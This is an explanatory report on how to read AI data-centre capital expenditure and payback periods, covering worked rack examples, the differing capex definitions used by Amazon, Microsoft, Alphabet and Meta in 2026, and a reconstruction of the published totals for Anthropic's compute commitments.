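# Capital Expenditure on AI Data Centres and the Payback Period of Frontier AI Labs

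## What is being built, who pays for it, and what a payback period measures

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) train and run their models in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised computers. Much of the money comes from the capital expenditure (capex) of the largest technology firms, which is their spending on assets that last more than a year, such as buildings, power equipment and servers. Those firms' capex passed $400 billion in 2025 and was on course to rise a further 75% in 2026, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA adds that the companies can no longer fund this spending from their own balance sheets alone, so the pace of building now depends partly on what outside investors expect to earn. A payback period, the time an investment takes to return its cost,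 is a simple way to express that expectation as a number.

### The parts of an AI data centre

Servers, the computers that do the work, stand in rows of cabinets called racks. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* lists the other equipment as storage systems, networking equipment that links the machines, cooling, and batteries and generators for power cuts. In an AI data centre, most of the computing happens on GPUs, chips that come mostly from Nvidia. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times the draw of a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the industry's size and cost from satellite images, permits and company filings. Air carries heat away too slowly at that density, so operators pump liquid through metal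 plates on the chips and expel the heat outdoors. Electricity comes from the grid, from gas turbines on the site, or from both.

These parts age at very different speeds, which strongly affects payback. A building or a substation can serve several generations of computers. Servers have the shortest life of these parts, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that they make up about 60% of the total cost of owning and running a large site.

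Companies quote the size of a site in gigawatts (a gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the average draw of Seattle). Power limits how many chips a site can run, and it is so hard to obtain that it largely determines where companies build. A chip count would also mean less with each new generation of chips, while the grid connection stays the same. At more than 100 kilowatts a rack, a gigawatt of computing equipment is fewer than 10,000 racks, or fewer than 720,000 GPUs. The largest site in operation in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, had just passed one gigawatt, with about 1,037 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

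Data-centre figures given in gigawatts are comparable only if they count the same power. Besides the GPUs, the rest of the server, the network switches and the cooling all draw power. Epoch AI calculates that at peak the whole site needs about 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, so a one-gigawatt connection supports only about 0.4 gigawatts of GPUs. A typical site costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

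### Who pays whom

Hardware passes down a chain of companies, with each buyer paying the company above it. The chip maker at the top is usually Nvidia, though AMD also sells AI chips and Google and Amazon design their own. The chip maker often delivers to a server assembler and records the sale on delivery. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that weeks or months can then pass before the chips run in a data centre. The chip maker therefore records its revenue before any company further down the chain has earned anything from the chips.

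A developer builds the data centre, then either hands it over or rents it out. The company that fills it with servers is usually a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies. The main hyperscalers are Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent), and analysts usually add Meta and sometimes Oracle. According to Epoch AI, those five owned 71% of the world's AI compute (computing capacity for training and running AI models) at the end of 2025. The rest of the market includes neoclouds, younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

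CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, has described its method in detail. At the time of its *Prospectus*, in March 2025, it leased most of its data centres. It typically ordered servers only after a customer had signed a contract for the matching capacity, to avoid "large investments without certainty of payback". Many such contracts in the industry are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it. By the end of 2025 customers had signed for $66.8 billion of future service, with an average contract length of five years, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. CoreWeave still bears the risk that a customer will run out of money before its contract ends.

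Many of those customers are frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion from its own customers, according to its prospectus (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Most of that $5.6 billion becomes revenue for Amazon, Google and Anthropic's other suppliers, who use part of it to pay for chips. Adding up the revenue of the lab, the cloud company and the chip maker therefore counts the same customer's dollar several times.

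Not every lab fits this pattern. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division mostly use chips owned by their parent companies, which also run search, advertising and recommendation systems on them. The labs pay no rent, so outsiders have to guess how much of the parent's income the chips produced. Anthropic has begun to move up the supply chain. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the capacity from them for $125.2 billion over five years.

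### One rack over five years

Suppose a cloud company buys a server rack for $100 and rents it to a lab for $45 a year. The rack's operating cost, meaning the yearly cost of running it, is $10 for electricity, staff and repairs. The company expects the rack to last five years. The example leaves out tax and interest.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
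| Rent | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 225 |
| Operating cost | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Cash from operations | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 175 |
| Capital expenditure | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−65** | **35** | **35** | **35** | **35** | **75** |
| Depreciation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| **Profit** | **15** | **15** | **15** | **15** | **15** | **75** |

Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, so it subtracts the full $100 in the year the company spends it. Profit subtracts the $100 gradually, through a yearly depreciation charge of $20 over the rack's assumed life. Both measures total $75 by the end of that life, but in year 1 the company reports a profit of $15 while its cash falls by $65.

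The gap between profit and free cash flow widens when the company grows. If it buys two more racks in year 2 and four more in year 3, it owns seven racks in the third year and reports a profit of 7 × $15 = $105. Its free cash flow that year is 7 × $35 − 4 × $100 = −$155. Healthy and unhealthy businesses can both show rising profits and a growing cash drain, and their early years look much alike. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capex of five hyperscalers would exceed their cash from operations within months, which would make their combined free cash flow negative.

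### Four ways to measure the return

The simple payback period divides the cost by the yearly cash left after operating costs:

Payback = cost ÷ (yearly revenue − yearly operating cost) = 100 ÷ (45 − 10) ≈ 2.9 years

The payback formula excludes depreciation because depreciation is the same $100 spread over the rack's life. Dividing the $100 by the $15 profit left after depreciation counts the rack's cost twice and gives 6.7 years. If the cash varies from year to year, the payback period is the time it takes for the running total to reach the cost.

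A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in year 5 because it can earn a return in the meantime and because later cash is less certain, as the finance teaching notes of UBC Sauder (2020) explain. The simple payback period ignores this difference. The discounted payback period accounts for it by dividing the cash of year *t* by (1 + *r*) to the power *t*, where *r* is the yearly return that investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. At 10%, the rack's five payments of $35 are worth $31.8, $28.9, $26.3, $23.9 and $21.7 today. The discounted payback period is the time these amounts take to add up to $100, which is a little over 3.5 years.

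Net present value (NPV) uses all the discounted cash, including whatever arrives after payback:

NPV = −cost + cash₁ ÷ (1 + *r*) + cash₂ ÷ (1 + *r*)² + … + cashₙ ÷ (1 + *r*)ⁿ

The rack's five payments are worth $132.7 today, so its NPV is about $33. The internal rate of return (IRR) is the value of *r* at which the NPV is zero, about 22% for the rack. Under the textbook rules in OpenStax, a company should accept a project if its NPV is positive, or if its IRR exceeds what the company pays for its capital.

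The payback period has no such rule of its own. Saylor University's *The Payback Method* half-jokingly requires only that it be less than infinite. Setting a useful limit requires the asset's life and a discount rate. At a 10% discount rate, an asset that earns the same cash each year for five years has to pay back within 3.8 years. If the lab paid only $35 a year for the rack, leaving $25 after operating costs, the rack would pay back in four years, a year before the end of its life, but its owner would have earned more by investing the $100 elsewhere at 10%.

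Ranking projects by payback period can also put them in the wrong order. For example, two hypothetical projects might each cost $100. The first is a batch of chips that the owner rents out during a shortage, at prices that soon collapse. The second is a building with a grid connection, leased to a steady tenant.

| | Chips | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash after operating costs | $60, $40, $12, then nothing | $25 for ten years |
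| Simple payback | 2 years | 4 years |
| Total cash received | $112 | $250 |
| NPV at 10% | −$3 | +$54 |
| IRR | 7.6% | 21% |

The chips pay back twice as fast as the building, but they lose money once the investor allows for the cost of capital. The building is a much better investment. The payback period does not reflect this because nearly all of the building's advantage comes after the fourth year.

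Investors in AI hardware know this and use payback anyway, partly because the better measures require a forecast of how long the asset will keep earning, which nobody can make with much confidence. The $100 rack has an NPV of −$13 if it lasts three years, +$33 if it lasts five, and +$70 if it lasts seven, but its payback period is 2.9 years in all three cases. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site is also sensitive to asset life, and cutting the assumed life of the computing equipment from seven years to three nearly doubles the yearly cost.

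The same doubt applies to the building in the table. It beats the chips only if the tenant is still paying in year six, and six years is a long way ahead in this industry and, judging by surveys of chief financial officers, in most others. In *Presidential Address*, a paper on how companies make investment decisions, the surveyed firms considered their own forecasts reliable only two years out. A payback period measures how long an investor's money stays exposed to a wrong forecast. Investors would like to know more than that, but it may be the part they can estimate for an asset that a newer chip may undercut at any time.

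### Payback for a data centre, a lab and the industry

People who argue over whether AI spending "pays back" are often answering different questions, and their answers can differ widely. Suppose the lab still pays $45 a year for the $100 rack, but its customers pay only $30 a year for what the rack produces, and its investors cover the other $15.

The owner of a chip or a data centre needs rent to cover the purchase price before the hardware stops earning. Here it does so in 2.9 years, the same as before. Where the lab gets the money doesn't matter to the owner as long as the lab keeps paying the rent.

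The payback formula is harder to apply to a lab that rents its compute, because the lab has no purchase price to divide. Its upfront spending is on compute for research and for training new models, which it has to recover from customers after covering the cost of serving them. This spending is large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and training and running its products. The lab in the example never recovers its spending, because it loses $15 a year even before salaries. Anthropic is in a much better position. In the quarter that Forlini describes, it had a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, though that revenue also has to cover staff and all other costs.

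For the industry as a whole, payments between its members cancel out, so the payback period depends on what outside customers pay and what the industry has spent in total. On this basis, the rack earns $30 − $10 = $20 a year and takes five years to pay back, which is its entire life, so nobody earns a return on their capital. This matters in practice because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, have invested in it and buy its models, so some of the rent they collect may be money they put in themselves.

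## Reading capital expenditure in company accounts

The cost in a payback calculation usually has to come from the quarterly reports of a few large companies. These companies all publish capex, but they define it differently, and none reports its AI spending separately. For the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's capex was $78.7 billion, $75.9 billion or $51.1 billion, depending on the definition. All three figures are correct, but they suit different calculations.

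### Amazon's quarter under three definitions

The largest figure covers the whole company and includes finance leases, which the accounts treat much like purchases paid for with debt. The company records the full value of a lease on the day it starts, although it pays over many years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, uses this definition and gives $78.73 billion, up 118% from a year earlier.

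The figure of $75.9 billion for Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 comes from a Chinese report on its earnings call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). It counts only cash, which can be checked against Amazon's own releases. In the twelve months to September, Amazon (2026) had operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of −$42.4 billion, so it spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment, after subtracting what it received from sales and incentives. The same calculation for the twelve months to June, using Amazon's second-quarter release (2026), gives $169.0 billion. The later period includes the third quarter of 2026 instead of the third quarter of 2025, so spending was $41.7 billion higher in the 2026 quarter. *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025), in the trade magazine CRN, put the 2025 quarter at $34.2 billion, and adding the increase gives $75.9 billion.

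The smallest figure, $51.1 billion, covers only Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division. Amazon's total also includes robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). AWS is the closest match to AI data centres, although it also buys servers for ordinary cloud customers. A payback calculation that starts from $51.1 billion should also use AWS's income, which was $46.0 billion of revenue and $17.8 billion of operating profit in the quarter.

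The trend also depends on whether one counts spending by the whole company or only by its cloud division. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that Amazon spent about $54.7 billion in the second quarter, including $43.3 billion at AWS. In the third quarter, AWS's spending rose by about $8 billion, while spending elsewhere in the company rose from about $11 billion to about $28 billion. About two-thirds of the increase came from outside the cloud division, so Amazon's record quarter is weaker evidence of an AI surge than it first appears.

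Fitzgerald also puts AWS at "over 73%" of Amazon's capex, but his own figures for the quarter give 65% ($51.1 billion of $78.73 billion), or 67% with the cash total as the denominator. The previous quarter's share was 79%. The 73% figure best fits the nine months from January to September. Subtracting the other three companies from Fitzgerald's nine-month total leaves about $180 billion for Amazon, including about $47 billion in the first quarter. If AWS had the same 79% share in the first quarter as in the second, its share for the nine months comes to 73%. If this inference is right, both percentages are usable, with 65% covering the quarter and 73% the year so far.

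Amazon's guidance (its forecast to investors) is about $220 billion for 2026, raised from $200 billion in July and up from $128 billion spent in 2025. It covers cash spending by the whole company, most of it for AWS, so it should be compared with cash spending, not with the $78.7 billion. Amazon spent $89.9 billion in the first nine months of 2025, which leaves about $38 billion for the last quarter. Subtracting this from the $210.7 billion spent in the twelve months to September 2026 gives about $173 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The guidance therefore leaves only about $47 billion for the fourth quarter, far below the $75.9 billion spent in the third.

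Either Amazon expects its spending to fall sharply in the fourth quarter or it will exceed its forecast. A large one-off purchase outside AWS in the third quarter would explain both that quarter's jump and the expected fall, but Amazon attributes the increase over twelve months mainly to AI. It also expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, so a low fourth quarter would probably not be the start of a decline.

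### Why Microsoft's 2026 forecast is $190, $175 and $170 billion

Microsoft's fiscal year starts in July, so its report for July to September 2026 is for the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Its capex guidance, however, is for calendar 2026. The three figures in circulation are successive versions of the same forecast:

| Date of call | Forecast for calendar 2026 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
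| April 2026 | about $190 billion | includes about $25 billion for dearer components |
| July 2026 | about $175 billion | more building leases fall outside capex |
| October 2026 | about $170 billion | outside suppliers delivered capacity late |

The July change came from a decision by Microsoft (2026) to extend the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25. US accounting rules generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and many companies use 75% as the threshold. A 15-year lease on a new building covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so the same contract can become an operating lease, which is closer to ordinary rent. Microsoft includes finance leases in capex and excludes operating leases. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

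Some readers mistook the change for a cut. The Chinese finance site 金融界, in *微软破局“AI烧钱恐慌”！Q4业绩全线超预期* (2026), reported that Microsoft had lowered its fiscal 2027 spending from $190 billion to $175 billion, which calmed fears of unlimited spending on AI. But the forecast was for a different year, and Microsoft still planned to use the same buildings.

The reclassification can make a payback period look shorter even though the business itself hasn't changed. Suppose a cloud company buys $60 of servers, leases a building worth $30, and takes in $30 a year after all operating costs except rent. With a finance lease, capex is $90 and the simple payback is three years. With an operating lease, capex is $60, rent of perhaps $3 a year becomes an operating cost, and payback is 60 ÷ 27, or 2.2 years.

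Late deliveries caused October's reduction. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, against a forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood said that some capacity from outside suppliers was late and that she expects it in the first half of 2027. She also said that demand still exceeded supply (Microsoft, 2026, *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*). Under the definition used in April, the October forecast would be about $185 billion, which is the better figure to compare with earlier years.

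Microsoft's $45.2 billion of capital expenditure included $7.4 billion of finance leases. It separately reported paying $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. The leases and cash payments add up to more than $45.2 billion because Microsoft counts equipment as capital expenditure when it receives it and may pay for it in a different quarter.

### Adding the companies together

The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count.

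| $ billion | Third quarter | First nine months | 2026 guidance | Left for fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | about 180 | about 220 (cash) | about 47 (cash) |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 132 | 195–205 | 63–73 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 117 | about 170 | over 50 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 86 | 135–145 | 49–59 |

The total combines figures that define capital expenditure differently. Using cash spending for Amazon and Microsoft lowers it to about $202 billion, and counting only AWS for Amazon lowers it to about $183 billion. Meta has no large cloud division to separate out, so its figure covers the whole company.

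Company guidance adds up to $720–740 billion for 2026, slightly less than July's total of $720–745 billion. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft's delay lowered both ends of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft's lease change had already cut the July total by $15 billion. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript* gave a forecast of $175–185 billion in February. The company later raised it to $180–190 billion and then, in July, to $195–205 billion (S&P Global, 2026).

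TrendForce, a market research firm, gives a much larger total for 2026, $957 billion. It counts nine companies, adding Oracle and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). If TrendForce used the same definitions as the companies, the five extra companies would account for roughly $220–240 billion. The two totals are compatible, but only TrendForce's covers much of the Chinese market.

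The 2027 forecasts differ in more than which companies they cover. TrendForce expects its nine companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion, a rise of 60%, where it had earlier forecast 50%. Fitzgerald thinks his four will probably spend $1 trillion, a rise of 35–39%. At TrendForce's growth rate, those four would spend about $1.15–1.18 trillion. The companies have said only that spending will rise, in phrases such as "increase significantly", so any figure for 2027 is so far an analyst's estimate.

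### What Alphabet's split shows about AI spending

Alphabet gives more detail than most companies about its capital expenditure. It said the vast majority of its $51.4 billion went on technical infrastructure, the computers and buildings behind its services. About 65% of that infrastructure spending was for servers and networking equipment, which Alphabet generally depreciates over six years, and 35% was for data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

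If all $51.4 billion were technical infrastructure, Alphabet would have spent $33.4 billion on servers and networking and $18.0 billion on data centres. These are upper limits, because some of the money went elsewhere. Spreading them over the stated lives gives a rough idea of the yearly depreciation that a single quarter's spending creates:

Servers and networking: $33.4 billion ÷ 6 ≈ $5.6 billion a year

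Data centres: $18.0 billion ÷ 40 to $18.0 billion ÷ 7 ≈ $0.5–2.6 billion a year

Servers and networking would therefore account for 68% to 93% of the depreciation, compared with 65% of the spending. A buyer has to earn back most of the money within about six years, or sooner if newer chips make the servers uncompetitive.

The split doesn't show how much Alphabet spent on AI. The 65% includes servers that run Search and YouTube, and the 35% includes buildings and cooling for AI data centres. Alphabet has also begun selling systems built on its TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, and it mentioned the cost of the inventory for those sales as a drain on its cash. A TPU counts as capex if Alphabet installs it in its own data centre and as inventory if Alphabet holds it for sale, although both use up cash.

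Microsoft similarly divides its spending into long-lived assets, such as buildings, and short-lived ones, mainly GPUs and general-purpose processors (CPUs). Short-lived assets were about three-quarters of its capex in the third quarter, or $34 billion. A year earlier they were roughly half of $34.9 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent research firm. Spending on short-lived assets therefore nearly doubled from about $17 billion, while spending on long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to about $11 billion.

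This suggests that Microsoft is filling buildings it already has, but the change in lease accounting weakens the evidence. Since July, Microsoft's capex has excluded some new buildings, which automatically raises the share of everything left. The category also covers more than AI. Hood said customers were building products that use both AI and non-AI infrastructure, and the CPUs serve both.

The best available estimate of AI spending is therefore a range. Amazon spent at most about $51 billion on data centres in the quarter, unless it bought AI equipment outside AWS, and an unknown part of that was for AI. Analysts who quote a single figure for AI capex have either assumed a share or used the total.

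### Higher prices and larger orders

Part of the growth in spending comes from higher prices for the same equipment. On its April call, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion forecast, or 13%, to higher component prices. On later calls it singled out memory and storage.

If the same 13% applied to all four companies, higher prices would account for about $28 billion of their third-quarter spending. Without that $28 billion, spending would have grown about 60% from a year earlier instead of 84%. This is only a rough estimate, because the four buy different chips under different contracts and Microsoft did not say that its $25 billion was measured against prices a year earlier.

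Market-wide figures show a larger effect, but they are harder to interpret. The research firm IDC found that worldwide server revenue rose 52% in the second quarter of 2026 while the number of servers rose 15.4%, so the average server cost about 32% more. Much of that increase may come from a shift towards AI servers, which cost many times as much as ordinary ones and so raise the average even if no price changes.

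Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in the quarter to July, mainly because it sold more of them and less because of higher prices. TrendForce expects prices to contribute more in 2027. It forecasts that AI server revenue will grow by more than 90% and shipments by almost 36%, which implies about 40% more revenue per server. It attributes part of the increase to shortages, especially of memory, and part of its higher spending forecast to suppliers who want payment in advance. Newer racks also do more computing, so a higher price per server may still mean a lower price per unit of compute. Microsoft's $25 billion figure is more useful for estimating payback because it isolates the price of components.

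An increase from $165 billion to $190 billion is 15%. If the $100 rack from the earlier example cost 15% more, or $115, and still brought in $35 a year after operating costs, its payback period would rise from 2.9 years to 3.3. The owner can avoid this by charging more, and Hood said in July that new contracts allowed Microsoft's prices to reflect the higher costs. Customers on older fixed-price contracts would not pay the increase.

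### Chips that count as spending before they work

A company records the cost of a chip on delivery, which can be weeks or months before the chip has the building, cooling and power it needs to generate revenue. Reported capital expenditure can therefore include chips stored in a warehouse because their site has no electricity yet.

The delay doesn't show up in profit, even though the company has already spent the cash, because a company normally starts to depreciate equipment only when it is ready for use. If the $100 rack waits six months, its owner gets the money back 3.4 years after buying it instead of 2.9. The rack may also earn money for a shorter time, since rival chips keep improving while it sits in storage.

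Companies say little about how many chips are waiting to be used. Microsoft reports how much it has shortened "dock-to-live" time, the period from a chip's delivery to its first use. It cut this by nearly 50% over fiscal 2026 for new GPUs in its largest regions, and by about another 20% in the following quarter for the GB300, a recent Nvidia model. These percentages suggest that the delays had been long enough to be worth reducing, but without the number of days, readers cannot use them to calculate the value of idle chips.

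Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave a different measure, saying that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is roughly 570,000 a quarter. An outsider would also need to know how many chips Amazon received in the same period to work out whether the number in its warehouses was growing.

Shortages of power and buildings can also lower capex. Delayed deliveries reduced Microsoft's capex in the third quarter, because a finance lease enters capex only when it begins. A late site can therefore make a company's capex look low if it was waiting to lease the whole facility, or high if the chips arrived first.

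### Free cash flow

Free cash flow avoids some of these problems because it is based on cash actually received and paid. Amazon's fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. It was $1.2 billion for the twelve months to March 2026, according to Amazon's first-quarter release (2026), then −$7.6 billion for the twelve months to June and −$42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. Operating cash flow rose by 29% over the last of these periods, so the decline came from higher spending and not from a weaker business.

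In the third quarter, Alphabet's free cash flow was −$9.1 billion, though this includes the TPU inventory and a European Commission fine as well as capex. Meta's also turned negative (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Microsoft's was $18.6 billion, and the company expects it to stay positive throughout fiscal 2027.

Leases distort free cash flow too. Microsoft's figure of $18.6 billion leaves out the $7.4 billion of finance leases that began in the quarter. If it had paid cash for those assets, its free cash flow would have been about $11 billion. Repayments on a finance lease count as paying down debt, so they never reduce free cash flow in its usual form. Amazon used to publish a stricter version that subtracted repayments on finance leases and similar obligations. In the twelve months to September 2024, its free cash flow was $47.7 billion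 on the usual measure and $44.9 billion on the stricter one. Payments on an operating lease do reduce operating cash flow, so Microsoft's change in July lowers its capex now and its free cash flow later.

Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62.4 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, down from $150.6 billion for the twelve months to June. Free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was therefore about $88 billion lower than in the third quarter of 2025. The four companies generated $209 billion in the twelve months to September 2025, an average of about $52 billion a quarter. If the third quarter of 2025 was average, free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was about −$36 billion, a shortfall the companies have to fund from savings or outside investors. This estimate agrees with Epoch AI's June projection, which covered these four and Oracle.

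## Counting commitments that have not yet become capital expenditure

Companies can commit to spending years before it appears as capital expenditure. At the end of the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of what it called "pre-commencement leases and other obligations" (quoted by Fitzgerald). Together these total about $1.08 trillion, more than five times the capex Alphabet expects for 2026. The labs have made commitments on a similar scale, with published totals for Anthropic alone ranging from $475 billion to more than $900 billion.

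### Where companies disclose what they have promised

| Obligation | What it is | Where to find it | When it becomes capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitment | A contractual promise to buy goods or services later | Notes to the accounts, sometimes the earnings call | When equipment arrives, but never for electricity or services |
| Lease signed but not begun | A contract for a building or chips that the owner has not yet handed over | Lease note in the accounts | On the start date if it is a finance lease and the company counts those, otherwise never |
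| Joint venture | A separate company that owns the data centre, with the tenant as part-owner | Notes on investments and leases | Usually never for the tenant, which pays rent |
| A lab's cloud contract | A promise to buy compute from a cloud company | The lab's prospectus, or the supplier's backlog (signed sales not yet delivered) | Never for the lab, but the supplier's capex rises as it builds |

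Alphabet said its $924 billion of agreements cover technical infrastructure, inventory, leases and energy. An unknown part of this, including electricity and the TPUs that Alphabet sells, will never count as capex, so the total is not a capex forecast.

Leases that have not begun are easy to miss because they are not yet on the balance sheet. Amazon had about $165 billion of them this autumn, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Anthropic is a more extreme case. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started and $265.6 billion of purchase commitments, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Six months earlier, those leases totalled $50.2 billion and the purchase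 commitments $54.6 billion.

Joint ventures keep even more of the cost out of capex. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas and will rent the finished sites, starting in 2028 and 2029. It has committed $8.2 billion, 20% of the expected $41 billion cost. Other investors put up the remaining $32.8 billion, nearly as much as Meta's entire capex in the third quarter. Fitzgerald is unsure whether Meta's own share will show up in its capex or only as an investment on the balance sheet. Companies normally record a minority stake as an investment, so possibly none of the $41 billion will appear as Meta's capex. An analyst who calculates Meta's payback from capex therefore needs to subtract the future rent from its income, or the calculation will leave out the cost of using the buildings.

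### Anthropic's contracts by supplier

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The prospectus names the main suppliers and describes when Anthropic can leave each contract. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the October terms, and Sean covers the November changes. The table's Broadcom terms and AMD figure come from an earlier confidential draft seen by Reuters and described in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

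| Supplier | Contract type | Amount | Term | Does Anthropic pay even if it uses less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud services | At least $114.5 billion, raised to $121.3 billion in November | April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes, it pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | Cloud services | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes, it pays the shortfall |
| Microsoft | Cloud services | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Yes, except for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
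| Broadcom | Lease of TPU systems | About $161 billion | Five years | Yes, unless one side defaults |
| SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX | Cloud services on Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Until early 2027, then either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
| Nscale and Lambda, two neoclouds | Cloud services | About $85 billion | Six years for the larger deal | Probably in part |
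| AMD | AI computing capacity | Over $20 billion expected | Not reported | No minimum reported |
| Google and others | Additional TPU capacity | Estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on what suppliers deliver |

The $85 billion for Nscale and Lambda is what remains of a larger published total after subtracting the other suppliers. It fits press reports from late August, when Vested Finance's *Anthropic's $35 Billion Cloud Deal* put the Lambda agreement at $35 billion and another, apparently with Nscale, at roughly $45 billion. The Nscale and Lambda contracts are probably cancellable in part, because AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classes $218 billion of Anthropic's contracts as partly cancellable. SpaceXAI accounts for $120.5 billion of that, and Nscale and Lambda are the most likely source of most of the rest.

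### Why the published totals differ

Nearly all the totals can be rebuilt by adding different rows of the table.

| Published total | Rows that produce it |
|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI ($389.9 billion), plus Nscale and Lambda |
| About $637 billion | The $475 billion plus the Broadcom leases |
| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion, plus chip leases without interest ($125 billion), plus the top estimate for additional TPU capacity ($150 billion) |
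| Roughly $800 billion | The $637 billion, plus AMD, plus the additional TPU capacity |
| At least $518 billion | The older draft: Google $111.1 billion, Amazon $110 billion, Microsoft $31.4 billion, Broadcom $161.2 billion, SpaceXAI $84.5 billion, AMD $20 billion |

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the $475 billion figure and the $389.9 billion subtotal, and names the two neoclouds. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which 70% is non-cancellable. These are almost certainly the contracts behind the $637 billion. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom make up about 68% of that sum, close to Tully's 70%.

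The calculations behind the $750 billion and $800 billion totals are less certain. Kahn says only that the $750 billion comes from adding chip leases. With the top TPU estimate, the $125.2 billion of payments under Anthropic Direct, which Forlini notes excludes interest, brings the sum to $750.2 billion. Broadcom's $161 billion may well be the same leases with interest included, since five equal yearly payments at 9% interest would turn $125.2 billion into about $161 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, both arrive at roughly $800 billion, which fits if they counted the interest, AMD and the additional TPU capacity.

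The six parts of the $518 billion add up almost exactly, but the total describes an earlier state of the contracts. Between that draft and the October filing, the SpaceXAI ceiling rose by $36 billion, Microsoft's minimum rose by $13.5 billion, and the list grew to include the neoclouds. The $518 billion is also close to the tally in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, an outside count made before the prospectus was public, but the two totals may not count the same things. Adding Anthropic's leases and purchase commitments in June to the $245 billion it signed or amended afterwards gives $832 billion, close to the $800 billion figure, but Global Data Center Hub warns that those measures overlap.

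Forlini's own total of $542–567 billion combines a $417 billion group of contracts with the additional TPU capacity. She dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but Anthropic's leases and purchase commitments came to only about $105 billion on that date. Anthropic therefore probably signed most of the $417 billion afterwards.

Anthropic left the figure for its total compute commitments blank in October. On 2 November it gave the total as $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, the best one to use now. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

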